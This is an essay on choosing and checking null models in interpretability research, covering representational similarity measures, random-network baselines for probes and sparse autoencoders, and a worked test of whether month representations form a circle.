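CKA and mutual neighbours differ in scale, but also in that CKA compares numerical values while mutual neighbours compares only which inputs are closest. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, therefore compared a global structure without using the size of the distances. For each model they built a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of n − 1 links that connects all n inputs, and counted the links that two models shared. After the same calibration, this overlap still increased with capability, so they concluded that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods.

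But every minimum spanning tree includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of the shared links in the vision–language pairs they studied. The other shared links were more common than expected by chance but had no established trend with model size. The tree result therefore mostly repeats the neighbour result with k = 1.

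A better argument for global agreement is that CKA can be below 1 even when two models rank all distances identically. This happens when one model's distances are a nonlinear but always increasing function of the other's, which leaves every neighbour list and spanning tree the same. Shi and colleagues prove that two common training objectives can produce this difference in a simplified model. A low CKA is therefore poor evidence that two models differ in which inputs they place far apart.

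Rank correlations between distances avoid this problem, and their chance level is close to zero. Picozzi applied the calibration of Gröger and colleagues to ten language models, using the distances between their next-word predictions. The average rank correlation was 0.879 before calibration and 0.869 after, whereas CKA between middle-layer activations kept only 74% of its value. The rank correlations show strong global agreement, but only between outputs, and the agreement was about the same for larger models. This is better evidence that language models share a geometry than that they converge with scale.

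### Do the distances agree too?

Gröger and colleagues also report that models agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how close those neighbours are. They measured agreement on closeness with a version of CKA in which the similarity between two inputs falls off steeply with distance. At the steepest setting, the raw scores were close to 1 and most calibrated scores were near zero. That test probably had little power, because at that setting each input is similar only to itself and both models' similarity matrices are close to the identity matrix. Shuffling the inputs barely changes such a matrix, so real and shuffled scores would be nearly equal even if the distances agreed well.

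You and colleagues have a more informative test. They kept the shared neighbours but gave each one a weight of

exp(−|log(D_X/D_Y)| / t),

where D_X and D_Y are its distances in the two models, each divided by that model's 90th-percentile distance. As t shrank, the similarity scores fell and their trend with capability flattened. The same happened for the links of the spanning trees.

How much we can learn about distances from this depends on t. At t = 1, a 10% mismatch lowers the weight to 0.91. At t = 0.01, a 1% mismatch lowers it to 0.37 and a 10% mismatch to less than 0.0001. The strictest setting, t = 0.0001, requires distances to match within about 0.01%, which we would hardly expect of two separately trained networks. The models clearly don't share exact distances but may share approximate ones.

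### How near is a neighbour?

Ten neighbours are the nearest 1% of 1,024 inputs, which is a fairly broad neighbourhood, but only the nearest 0.001% of a million. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) tested sets of up to 15 million image–caption pairs and found that mutual-neighbour scores collapse as the set grows if k, the number of neighbours, stays fixed. With more candidates, the nearest neighbours are better matches in both the image model and the language model, but they are often no longer the same in both.

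The scores collapse even though the models stay the same. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the collapse to keeping k fixed, because the k nearest neighbors span shorter distances in a larger set. When they increased k in proportion to the number of inputs, the scores stayed nearly stable. Vision and language models therefore agree fairly well about the nearest 1% of inputs, but much less about the nearest few in a million. "Local" in the Aristotelian hypothesis has to mean something like the nearest 1%, so the hypothesis is close to the claim that the models share coarse categories.

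### Shared inputs still count as agreement

The calibration uses a null in which the two sets of activations are unrelated, so it has the same weakness as an ordinary shuffle of prompts that share templates. If the images show birds, buildings and football matches, a vision model and a language model that both separate these subjects will score above the null even if they have nothing else in common. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) makes the related point that the models and their capacity are unlikely to explain alignment fully, because activations also depend on the inputs.

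Gröger and colleagues tested one case of shared inputs by passing the same Gaussian inputs through two unrelated random networks. Raw CKA rose with width while calibrated CKA stayed at zero, so they concluded that sharing inputs alone does not create agreement after calibration.

That conclusion depends on the inputs having little structure. For two random linear networks with d outputs each, we estimate that CKA with unlimited data is about

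d / (d + effective dimension of the inputs).

The CKA between two random networks is near zero only if the inputs have a much higher effective dimension than the networks have outputs. With 1,024 outputs and inputs of effective dimension 50, the CKA would be about 0.95, because random projections roughly preserve distances. Shuffling 1,024 inputs would give a chance level of about 0.05, so calibration would leave nearly all of this similarity.

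In 2022 Tianyu Cui and colleagues proposed deconfounded similarity for this problem. It uses regression to remove the similarities between inputs from each model's similarity matrix, then computes RSA or CKA on what remains. Gröger and colleagues mention the method but do not apply it to their 204 pairs. Applying it to images and captions would also require choosing which input similarities to remove. Pixel similarity, for example, would not reflect that two very different photographs both show birds.

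A simpler check is to shuffle captions only among images of the same subject. The models' similarity would then exceed the null only if they shared distinctions within a subject. Gröger and colleagues recommend such restricted shuffles for grouped samples, and their calibration allows them.

Defenders of the Platonic hypothesis could reply that shared subjects are part of the reality that models are supposed to converge on, so removing them would remove some of the effect. This is a reasonable defense of the claim that models come to represent the same world, but less so of the claim that they share a detailed geometry, since separating birds from buildings requires very little geometric detail. Shared inputs can't fully explain why more capable models align more closely, because every pair of models was compared on the same images and captions. More capable models would have to pick up the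 common structure better, which is close to what the hypothesis predicts.

### A null that keeps the size of each word's shift

In Picozzi's comparison of language models, the stricter, magnitude-matched null described earlier, which keeps the size of each word's shift, accounted for about 91% of the overlap between the models' leading output directions. A null of no relationship can leave that much of the overlap unexplained. Picozzi attributes this part to the models' similar output distributions, since words that are probable in one model tend to be probable in the others, and their probabilities can shift further.

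The remaining overlap of 0.063 is small and varies across directions and model pairs. On a second set of prompts, built from templates, it was 0.080 for the leading directions and 0.013 for those beyond the ninetieth. It was also larger for models of the same family (0.088) than for models of different families (0.064). Sharing a tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, made no difference by itself. The overlap beyond word probabilities is therefore concentrated in the directions with the largest effect on the output, and some of it reflects shared training rather than general convergence.

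An offset shared by all of a model's vectors can also hide its agreement with other models. Picozzi compared the cosines between unembedding vectors across models and found that one model's cosines were negatively correlated with those of every other model. After Picozzi subtracted each model's average vector, agreement between families rose from 0.498 to 0.885. The overlap of 0.063 did not change, because it is computed from covariances, which already exclude the mean.

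## Can interpretability metrics tell a trained network from a random one?

A researcher can also randomise the network itself by replacing the learned weights with random ones, then repeating the whole analysis with the same architecture and input text. If the random network gives an equally strong result, the result isn't evidence of anything the network learned. Reproducing the animal hierarchy with an untrained unembedding matrix was a small test of this kind.

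*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several ways to build such a null. These methods keep different parts of the trained network, so they suit different questions. In the table, an embedding is the vector a model looks up for each token before its first layer, and a block is one layer's weights.

| What the researcher changes | What stays the same | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Redraws all weights | Architecture and input text | Does the result require any training? |
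| Redraws all weights except the embeddings | Also the learned token vectors | Do the layers add anything to the embeddings? |
| Redraws one block | The rest of the network | Does the result depend on what that block learned? |
| Uses an earlier checkpoint | The training up to that point | When does the result appear? |
| Rotates the activations at random | All distances and angles | Does the result depend on individual coordinates? |

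A rotation preserves all distances and angles, so a cosine, a simplex or a CKA score would be the same in every surrogate, which makes rotation useless as a null for them. It suits claims about single coordinates, for example that one of them tracks sentiment. Redrawing one block gives later blocks inputs unlike any they received in training, so a result measured in those later blocks may disappear because they no longer work properly.

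### Film reviews and a BERT with random weights

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through a BERT model with random weights and averaged the activations over each sentence. Some principal components of these averages correlated with whether the review was positive, at p < 0.05. This analysis deliberately omitted the correction for multiple tests, which the correlations would probably not survive, according to the paper. A simple probe on the same activations also predicted sentiment better than chance. A random network still gives each word its own vector, so the average activation depends on which words a sentence contains, and a probe can learn which words are common in negative reviews.

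The paper then trained the same kind of probe on a pretrained BERT and on 100 copies with random weights. It computed p-values with the usual permutation formula, using random networks in place of shuffles. With 1,000 review sentences, every layer of the pretrained model beat random guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was significantly better than the random copies at the 5% level. At each layer, at least five of the 100 random networks did as well as the pretrained one. The pretrained model's advantage grew towards the later layers, though, and 1,000 sentences is a small sample for a probe with 768 coordinates. The result therefore shows only that this probing experiment is poor evidence that BERT represents sentiment, not that BERT lacks such a representation.

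The paper used 500 sentences to test part-of-speech prediction. Only the middle layers beat the random copies, and by much less than they beat a baseline that always guesses the most common tag. Much of the information about a word's part of speech is in the word itself, since "the" is nearly always a determiner, and that information survives a pass through random layers.

The last experiment used Pythia-160m, a small open language model, and predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The null kept the embeddings and redrew the blocks at random. A probe on the embeddings alone had an R² of about 0.45. With the random blocks, R² fell to about 0.38 by the last layer, while the trained blocks raised it slightly. By the final layers, the trained model was about 25 standard deviations above the null. That number is large because the random copies differ so little from one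 another, not because the gain in R² is large.

The model learned the geography in its embeddings, so the comparison supports the claim that the layers add little to it, but not the claim that the model has no map of the world. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) trained only a transformer's input and output embeddings and left everything between them random. These models solved all four algorithmic tasks tested, and for modular addition (adding numbers as on a clock face) the learned embeddings formed circles. A null model that kept these embeddings would reproduce the circles, even though training had produced them.

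### Sparse autoencoders on random Pythia models

Many researchers judge an SAE by automatic interpretability. A language model reads texts that activate a feature and writes an explanation, and a language model then uses the explanation to predict where the feature is active. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, a paper for ICLR 2026, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a high interpretability score requires a trained network. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained a separate SAE on each selected layer. Each SAE had 64 times as many features as the activations have coordinates, with 32 features active at a time. They then scored 100 features from each SAE.

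Besides the trained models, they used three kinds of random network and a control:

- the model's own weights before any training
- Gaussian weights with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix
- the same Gaussian weights, but with the trained embeddings and unembeddings kept
- as a control, the trained network with a new random vector in place of the embedding every time a token occurs.

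In Pythia-6.9b, the interpretability scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored near chance. Random networks also scored closer to trained ones than to the control on standard reconstruction measures. In the smallest models, random networks scored noticeably lower on interpretability than trained ones. An earlier study also found that the score separated trained from random one-layer transformers, so the overlap may depend on model size.

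The control has learned weights but no consistent input, while the random networks have consistent input but no learned weights. Comparing them shows that the score depended more on whether each token had a fixed vector than on whether the network had learned anything. One feature from a fully random network was active on "Stark" in Starkville, in a company called Stark Raving Solutions and in Tony Stark. A feature tied to a single token is easy to describe and predict, although the automatic explanation for this one was about people or entities with authority.

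Heap and colleagues also explain why SAEs find features in random networks at all. Suppose an input x is a sum of a few active features plus noise,

x = Dz + ε,

where the columns of D are the feature directions and z is mostly zeros. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + Wε.

The same sparse z now appears along new directions, the columns of WD, so an SAE can still find it. In toy experiments, small random networks also made dense Gaussian inputs look sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open whether random transformers mostly preserve sparse structure or create it.

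An SAE that finds single-token features in a random network may be describing it correctly, since such a network mostly passes on token identity. A high interpretability score therefore doesn't show that a network has learned any computation. The score is also insensitive to the SAE's quality. On Pythia-1b, SAEs with only twice as many features as coordinates and four features active at a time reconstructed activations much worse but had similar interpretability scores.

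### Measures that do separate them

Heap and colleagues found that trained and random networks differ clearly in the entropy of each feature's activation over distinct tokens, which is zero when a feature is active on only one token. In trained models, entropy rose with depth. In random networks it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. High entropy alone doesn't show that a network is trained, because the control had the highest entropy. Only the trained models had features that were active on many different tokens and still matched their explanations well.

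The reproducibility of SAE features also distinguishes a trained network from a random one. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the SAEs' random starting weights. They called a feature stable if at least 95% of the other SAEs contained a feature with a cosine of 0.7 or more to it. The best match among the same number of isotropic random directions would have a cosine of about 0.14. About 52% of features were stable, and 10% reappeared in almost no other run. When they repeated this on a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable share fell sharply, although automatic interpretation could still give high scores.

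Feature stability depends on the type of SAE as well as the network. With an older type, 81% of features were stable on the trained GPT-2, but the SAE reconstructed the activations less well. A comparison between trained and random networks therefore needs the same SAE settings for both.

*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for concepts in small groups of a model's raw coordinates, without an SAE. Three trained models scored 0.76 to 0.84 (0.5 is chance), and versions with random weights scored 0.60 to 0.68. The random versions achieved 36% to 52% of the trained models' above-chance score, and the study attributes this to similarities between the input embeddings. When it searched for features without using labels, it found only one candidate in the random models, a meaningless group of words including "widely", "itched" and "installed". The study used one random version per model,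 so it can't show how much scores vary between random versions.

### Freezing half of a sparse autoencoder

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomised part of the SAE. An SAE has an encoder, which computes how active each feature is, and a decoder, which holds the feature directions. In the frozen-decoder version, the feature directions keep their random starting values throughout training. In the frozen-encoder version, the weights that determine which inputs activate a feature keep theirs. In the soft-frozen-decoder version, the feature directions can change, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.

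The table shows average results for one type of SAE on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Explained variance is the share of the activations' variance that the SAE reconstructs. Probing accuracy uses the single most predictive feature for each concept.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing accuracy | Causal editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
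| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The tie in causal editing comes from the soft-frozen decoder. Korznikov and colleagues argue that this decoder can hardly represent real features, because the probability that a given direction lies within a cosine of 0.8 of any starting vector is below 10⁻³¹⁵. But a soft-frozen direction does not have to match a feature exactly to be useful. If w₀ is the starting direction and f is a real feature at right angles to it, the SAE can learn

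w = 0.8 w₀ + 0.6 f,

which satisfies the constraint and has a cosine of 0.6 with f. The typical cosine between random directions in this model is 0.02. A soft-frozen decoder can therefore learn a great deal, and its scores are weak evidence that random directions do as well as learned ones. Tightening the constraint to a cosine of 0.95 lowered explained variance to 0.69 and the editing score to 0.68, but even then a direction could have a cosine of 0.31 with a feature.

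The fully frozen versions are better nulls, but each still trains half of the SAE. The frozen decoder's probing accuracy of 0.69 is not surprising, because probing uses the encoder's activations and that version's encoder is trained. The frozen encoder is the stricter baseline for probing, and it reached 0.64, or about 62% of the trained SAE's accuracy above the chance level of 0.5. It is also the stricter baseline for automatic interpretability. The soft-frozen decoder scored 0.88 and the trained SAE 0.90, but only about 30% of the frozen encoder's features scored above 0.7.

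Some of the other ties occur because the editing test has a floor. The test changes one fact, such as the country a model associates with Paris, and averages the success of that change with how well other facts stay unchanged. An edit that does nothing therefore scores about 0.5. On Llama 3 8B, one frozen SAE failed completely, with an explained variance of 0 and a probing accuracy of 0.5, but still scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. All the editing scores on that model were close to the floor, so the small gaps between them are weak evidence about the features.

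Across three layers, two types of SAE and five frozen versions, the trained SAE explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. It did significantly better on probing in 21 and on editing in 20. Each version had three training runs, so the test had little power, and the remaining comparisons are not evidence that the trained and frozen SAEs perform equally well.

Explained variance separates trained from frozen SAEs most reliably, but a high value does not show that an SAE has recovered the right features. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. One standard type of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only three features. Another type recovered 99.9% of the features, so the task was possible. When some features were much rarer than others, four types of SAE all explained 71% of the variance, but the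 type that had done best before recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9%.

A trained SAE can also be compared with partly trained versions of itself. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) saved 28 checkpoints from each of four SAEs and scored them on SAEBench, the collection of tests from which Korznikov and colleagues took their probing and editing tasks. Scores on some of the metrics declined as the SAEs trained. If a trained SAE tied with a random baseline on one of those metrics, that would be a reason to doubt the metric before doubting the SAE.

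### When a random network is too easy to beat

A trained network scoring worse than a random one is informative, but a better score may not be, because any difference between the two networks can lead us to reject the null hypothesis, even a difference unrelated to the claim.

When random networks serve as the null for a geometric claim, the most likely source of error is a difference in covariance between their activations and the trained network's. As in the earlier example, a cosine of 0.2 is unremarkable if the trained network's activations have an effective dimension of 50. But if the random networks' activations have an effective dimension of 1,000, the same cosine is more than six standard deviations from zero under the null. The alignment would then look remarkable, even though training may only have made the variance less even across directions. If the random networks had the lower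 effective dimension, the null would be too strict instead.

Heap and colleagues matched the mean and variance of the weights, but that doesn't fix this problem, because the covariance of activations also depends on how the layers' weights line up with one another. In other ways, though, their rescaled random networks were closer to the trained models than the same models were at initialization, probably because training changes the size of the weights.

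*To Align or Not To Align* (2026) measured how much training changes the geometry of vision models. A pretrained model and a random one shared on average 19% of each input's ten nearest neighbours, compared with 83% for two random networks with the same architecture. A random network therefore poorly approximates the trained model's neighbourhoods, and testing a claim with those neighbourhoods held fixed requires surrogates built from the trained activations.

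The 83% makes random networks a strict null for a different claim, that two models of the same architecture have learned a shared geometry. Shuffling the inputs instead would give a much lower chance level, so the two random networks would look strikingly similar even though neither has learned anything.

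## How should a researcher choose, check and report a null model?

The right null model depends on what else could have produced the result. A researcher can work through six steps:

1. Write the claim as a contrast with a duller explanation.
2. List the structure that the duller explanation would produce in the data.
3. Choose a null that keeps this structure and breaks only the claimed relation.
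4. Run the whole analysis on every surrogate, including each search and each fitted direction.
5. Measure the false positive rate on data with the dull structure but no effect, and the power on data with a planted effect.
6. Report the effect size and the null's spread along with the p-value.

### Do the months form a circle?

Suppose a researcher claims that the months form a circle in some layer of a language model. The claim is plausible. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) plotted activations from problems about weekdays and months, and the circle was visible in many layers but not all. Four duller explanations could produce a similar picture:

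- The researcher looked at so many layers and planes that twelve arbitrary points would look circular in one of them.
- The model represents only how warm each month is, so the months lie along a line from January to July, with April and October in about the same place.
- The months follow one another in order, as the numbers one to twelve do, but December and January don't meet.
- The circle comes from word statistics and has no special role in the model.

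There is good evidence for the last explanation. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) observe that how often two months appear near each other in text depends mainly on the number of months between them. They prove that the principal components of word vectors built from such counts are sines and cosines of the time of year, and that the leading pair traces a circle. Simple word vectors trained on Wikipedia show the circle too, even after every sentence that mentions two months is removed, because many other words also vary with the seasons. Reordering the months cannot rule this explanation out, since the word vectors would pass the same test. To claim that the model uses the circle to calculate dates, a researcher needs an intervention.

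A circle of points is also weak evidence for a continuous scale. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) examined a similar circle of weekdays in Llama-3.1-8B, where the weekdays behaved like seven separate states. Adding a clock time to the prompt moved a weekday's activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, whereas neighbouring weekdays were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far as clock times did. Pushing activations along the circle hardly changed the model's predicted hour, but pushing them equally far off the circle, along the difference between activations for late and early times, changed it by one to two hours.

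### A score for the circle

The statistic has to distinguish a circle from its rivals. In a given plane, centre the twelve months, rescale both axes to the same variance, and write the position of month m as the complex number z_m = x_m + i·y_m. Then

T = |Σ z_m e^(±2πim/12)|² / (12 Σ |z_m|²),

using whichever sign gives the larger value. T is the share of the months' variance that a regular circle in calendar order can explain, in either direction. It is 1 for a perfect circle and averages about 0.14 for random points.

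The rivals have higher T than random points. If one axis follows temperature perfectly and the other is unrelated to the calendar, T is at least 0.25 and averages about 0.4. An open sequence that bends into a horseshoe scores about 0.8, so even a very high T is poor evidence that the ends meet. The choice of plane can also hide irregularities. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the circles of weekdays and months look considerably distorted in three dimensions.

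### Four possible nulls

| Surrogates | What they keep | What a rejection counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve random words in random order | The model and the number of points | Any twelve words would do as well |
| Twelve matched words from another category | Also word frequency, length and a shared topic | Any close-knit category would do as well |
| Twelve covariance-matched points | The mean and covariance of activations at the layer | Uneven variance explains the circle |
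| The months in random order | The twelve activations exactly | The arrangement has nothing to do with the calendar |

Random words make too weak a null model. They vary widely in frequency and meaning, so one word often lies far from the rest. If a single word dominates one axis of a plane, T can't exceed about 0.51 in that plane, however the other eleven are arranged. Matched words avoid most of this problem, but suitable categories are scarce, and a researcher needs at least 19 of them to reach p = 0.05. A separate comparison with an ordered category, such as the numbers one to twelve, shows how well an open sequence scores.

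Drawing covariance-matched points independently at every layer makes the test too strict when the claim is that the months look circular in at least one layer. Real activations in neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the independently drawn surrogates have more separate chances to look circular than the months had. Building each surrogate from the activations of the same twelve real tokens at every layer avoids this.

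Reordering the months best matches a claim about calendar order, because it changes only their order. But this breaks the temperature pattern as well as the circle, so the test can reject when the model represents only temperature. A stricter null swaps only months that are about equally warm: February with December, March with November, April with October, May with September, and June with August. These five swaps give 32 arrangements. Making all five reverses the circle, which leaves T unchanged, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. With twelve months and one model, this test can't reject the temperature explanation at the 5% level, even if the circle is perfect.

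### Correcting for the search

Suppose the model has 32 layers, and in each layer the researcher tests the ten planes formed by pairs of the first five principal components, for a total of 320 tests. At the 5% level, the expected number of false hits is 16. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false hit is 1 − 0.95³²⁰, or more than 99.9999%. The real probability is lower because similar layers give correlated results, but even 40 independent tests would give 87%.

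For random points, T exceeds about 0.3 in 5% of planes, and the highest T among 320 independent planes exceeds about 0.6 in 5% of searches. A T of 0.5 has a p-value of about 0.002 if the plane was chosen in advance, but it is roughly the highest value that a typical search of 320 planes would find in random points.

The correction repeats the search on each surrogate:

1. Compute T for all 320 combinations and record the maximum.
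2. Reorder the months once, and use the same new order in every layer and plane.
3. Recompute all 320 scores and record the new maximum.
4. Repeat 999 times, and apply the permutation formula to the 1,000 maxima.

Winkler and colleagues describe this method for brain images, where each location is a separate test. Comparing every score with the same distribution of maxima gives each one a corrected p-value, so the researcher can also say which layers pass. Gröger and colleagues use the same idea for pairs of layers in two models. For most similarity measures, a shuffle only relabels distances already calculated, so shuffling is fast. Gröger and colleagues ran 200 shuffles with linear CKA in about 20 milliseconds per pair of layers on an old graphics card.

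Layers with a wide null distribution can dominate the maximum. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* found that this width differs greatly between layers. One remedy is to standardise each combination's score before taking the maximum, by subtracting the combination's null mean and dividing by its null standard deviation. Another is to convert every score to a p-value and record the smallest, but this needs many more surrogates. With 999 surrogates and 320 independent combinations, about 27% of the surrogates would reach the smallest possible p-value in at least one combination, so the corrected p-value could hardly fall below 0.27.

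The search also includes any fitting that uses the labels. If the researcher looks for the plane that best shows the calendar circle, twelve points in 4,096 dimensions will fit any order perfectly, so T will be 1 for every reordering. Refitting also mattered in *The Granularity Axis* (2026), which arranged 75 social roles in five levels, from micro to macro, and derived a direction from the difference between the two end levels. It reported strong evidence that the levels were in order when it kept this direction fixed and shuffled the labels 20,000 times, but weaker evidence when it rebuilt the direction for every shuffle. It also reported no significant separation between the top two levels under any of its nulls.

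A researcher cannot repeat some choices on surrogates, such as picking a layer after looking at plots. The usual remedy is to test on fresh data. Eftekharizadeh chose the layer on one set of questions and ran the final test once on another. In Llama-3.2-1B, one effect had an interval above zero on the questions used for selection but not on the final ones. Fresh prompts help less with the months, because new sentences do not change the chance arrangement of the same twelve averages.

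### How many surrogates?

With B surrogates, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1). A Bonferroni correction for the 320 tests requires p ≤ 0.05/320 = 1/6,400, so each combination needs at least 6,399 surrogates, or about two million scores in total. Even then, one surrogate that matches the real score makes the result non-significant. The maximum method treats the search as a single test, so 999 reorderings, or about 320,000 scores, allow a p-value as small as 0.001.

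Testing more claims requires still more surrogates. If the researcher tests four concepts in three models, each of the 12 tests needs p ≤ 0.05/12, and so at least 239 surrogates. When the null allows only a few arrangements, listing them all is better than drawing them at random. Phipson and Smyth show that the usual formula is slightly too conservative when arrangements are drawn with replacement, and that the error is largest when few distinct arrangements exist.

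### Checking the test on planted data

To measure the reordering test's false positive rate, the researcher needs data without a circle. The researcher can add a warm-to-cold axis to the activations of twelve fruits, then count how often the test finds a circle. If it often does, a rejection on the real months could equally be explained by temperature. Giving the fruits a random calendar order without adding this axis can't reveal a problem with the test, because the test is valid by construction when the order is random.

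Simulated data can only test a null model against the definition of "no effect" built into the simulation. *Difficulties in benchmarking ecological null models* criticises a popular benchmark in ecology on similar grounds and concludes that researchers should choose a null model for each case based on what they know about the system.

To estimate power, the researcher adds a circle of known size to the fruits' activations and repeats the full search. A circle that explains half of the variance in one plane would usually pass a test of that plane alone but could easily fail when the search covers 320 planes. Choosing the layer and plane in advance, perhaps using a different model, would recover much of the lost power.

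### When a null is too strict

The main danger discussed so far is a null that is too easy to beat, but a null that keeps too much of the data can also hide a real effect. *Surrogate data method applied to nonlinear time series* warns that over-constrained surrogates resemble the real data too closely, which makes the test less able to detect a difference. Alignment leakage in steering vectors is one form of this problem.

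Matching the covariance causes the problem when the feature creates the variance. Suppose activations have 100 dimensions with a variance of 1 in each. The researcher plants a seasonal feature by adding a vector of length s to the activations of summer texts and subtracting it from those of winter texts, which raises the variance along the seasonal direction to 1 + s². A direction fitted to separate prompts has a cosine of 0.8 with the planted one, so the fit has clearly worked. The researcher then compares this cosine with those of Gaussian surrogates that have the covariance of all the activations.

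| Length of the planted vector | Share of all variance along the seasonal direction | p-value for a cosine of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9% | 0.00006 |
| 10 | 51% | 0.19 |
| 30 | 90% | 0.66 |

Every row has the same cosine and a real feature. As the feature grows stronger, the surrogates point along it more often, so the evidence for it disappears. Before the feature was planted, chance cosines had a standard deviation of 0.1, so a cosine of 0.8 would have been eight standard deviations from zero.

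The researcher could estimate the covariance from texts unrelated to seasons. The planted feature would then be easy to detect, but the null would no longer control for the explanation that any two high-variance directions tend to align. If most of the variance is seasonal, the two explanations are nearly the same, and no choice of null can separate them. Ecologists have argued for decades about a similar case. Many of their nulls fix the number of sites where each species occurs, because some species spread more easily than others. But *Difficulties in benchmarking ecological null models* points out that competition may have made a species rare, in which case the null contains part of the effect being tested.

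Whether a null is too strict also depends on the statistic. If the months form a perfect circle, all their variance lies in one plane, and surrogates with the same covariance lie in that plane too. A test of how flat the arrangement is could never reject this null, but a test based on T could, because the surrogate points fall in the plane in no particular order.

A non-significant result is weak evidence against an effect if the test seldom detects planted effects of a plausible size, if the surrogates closely resemble the real direction, or if too few arrangements exist, as with the five temperature swaps. But if the test would have found a circle of the claimed size 90% of the time, failing to find one is good evidence against a circle that large.

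### What to report

Suppose the best of the 320 combinations has a T of 0.90. Over 9,999 reorderings, the best score averages 0.46 with a standard deviation of 0.07, and none reaches 0.90, so p = 0.0001. This is strong evidence for calendar order. But the numbers one to twelve, which form an open sequence, reach 0.82 in the same search, so the evidence that the months close into a circle rests on a difference of 0.08. The p-value alone would overstate that evidence. The researcher should then compare the distance between December and January with the distances between other neighbouring months.

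A reader also needs to know which properties of the data each null preserved, which texts and layer the researcher used to estimate any covariance, how the analysis treated unusual tokens, and how many layers, planes, prompts and statistics the researcher tried, including any they abandoned. If a null consists of surrogate directions, the report should also give their cosines with the real direction.

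### Do proposed standards agree?

Several recent papers propose standards for interpretability research. They agree that a favourable score is not enough, but disagree about whether to set a pass mark.

Eftekharizadeh sets the strictest rule. A control direction fitted to scrambled labels must account for less than half of the measured effect, even at the upper end of the 95% interval. The control's own effect must also be close to zero on a fixed scale. Eftekharizadeh set these limits before seeing the test data and kept them. Setting limits in advance prevents a researcher from moving them later, but the choice of 50% is a judgement. Picozzi's shared output directions would fail this rule because a null accounted for about 91% of the overlap. The remainder can still be a discovery if the researcher reports it as 9%.

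*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) favours minimal guidelines that the research community revises over time, and warns that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. It recommends running a method on random models or scrambled labels and checking that the results get worse, without saying by how much. This flexibility suits a young field, but a trained network that barely beats a random one would satisfy the guideline.

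*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks researchers to state their null models, their uncertainty and the scope of their claim, and to report how much the best explanation still gets wrong. If several explanations fit equally well, they should report them all. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) ask researchers making causal claims to list the assumptions under which an intervention identifies a mechanism, test at least one, and say how the conclusion would change if that assumption failed. These assumptions could remain untested even if a circular representation of the months beat every null model above.

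Lin and Liu found no section dedicated to these assumptions in ten papers or in a second sample of 30. The second count is weak evidence because the two people who coded those papers saw only titles, abstracts and publication details. They also often disagreed about whether a paper had partly disclosed its assumptions. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), eight annotators compared published claims with the methods behind them. Four of them, all language models, rated between 34% and 51% of the claims as stronger than the method supported. Agreement between the eight annotators was only moderate.

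Another open question is which null a result must beat. The toughest audit in *What topological and geometric structure do biological foundation models learn?* requires a result to beat all the nulls at once, yet the study rates the loops among genes as robust even though they failed the rewiring test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* holds that different nulls answer different questions and that authors should report their choice. That is easier to defend than requiring every result to pass the toughest audit, because one unsuitable null, such as the over-strict covariance match for the seasonal feature, would then be enough to reject a real effect. But a researcher who is free to choose can pick the null that is easiest to beat, so researchers should record, before running the test, the duller explanation they are trying to rule out.

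Standards are looser for exploratory work. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts studies that generate hypotheses, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* says its checklist is not a barrier to exploration, provided that authors keep their claims within the evidence. A researcher who notices a circle while browsing plots can publish it as an observation, but calling it a finding requires either correcting for the search or having chosen the layer and plane in advance.
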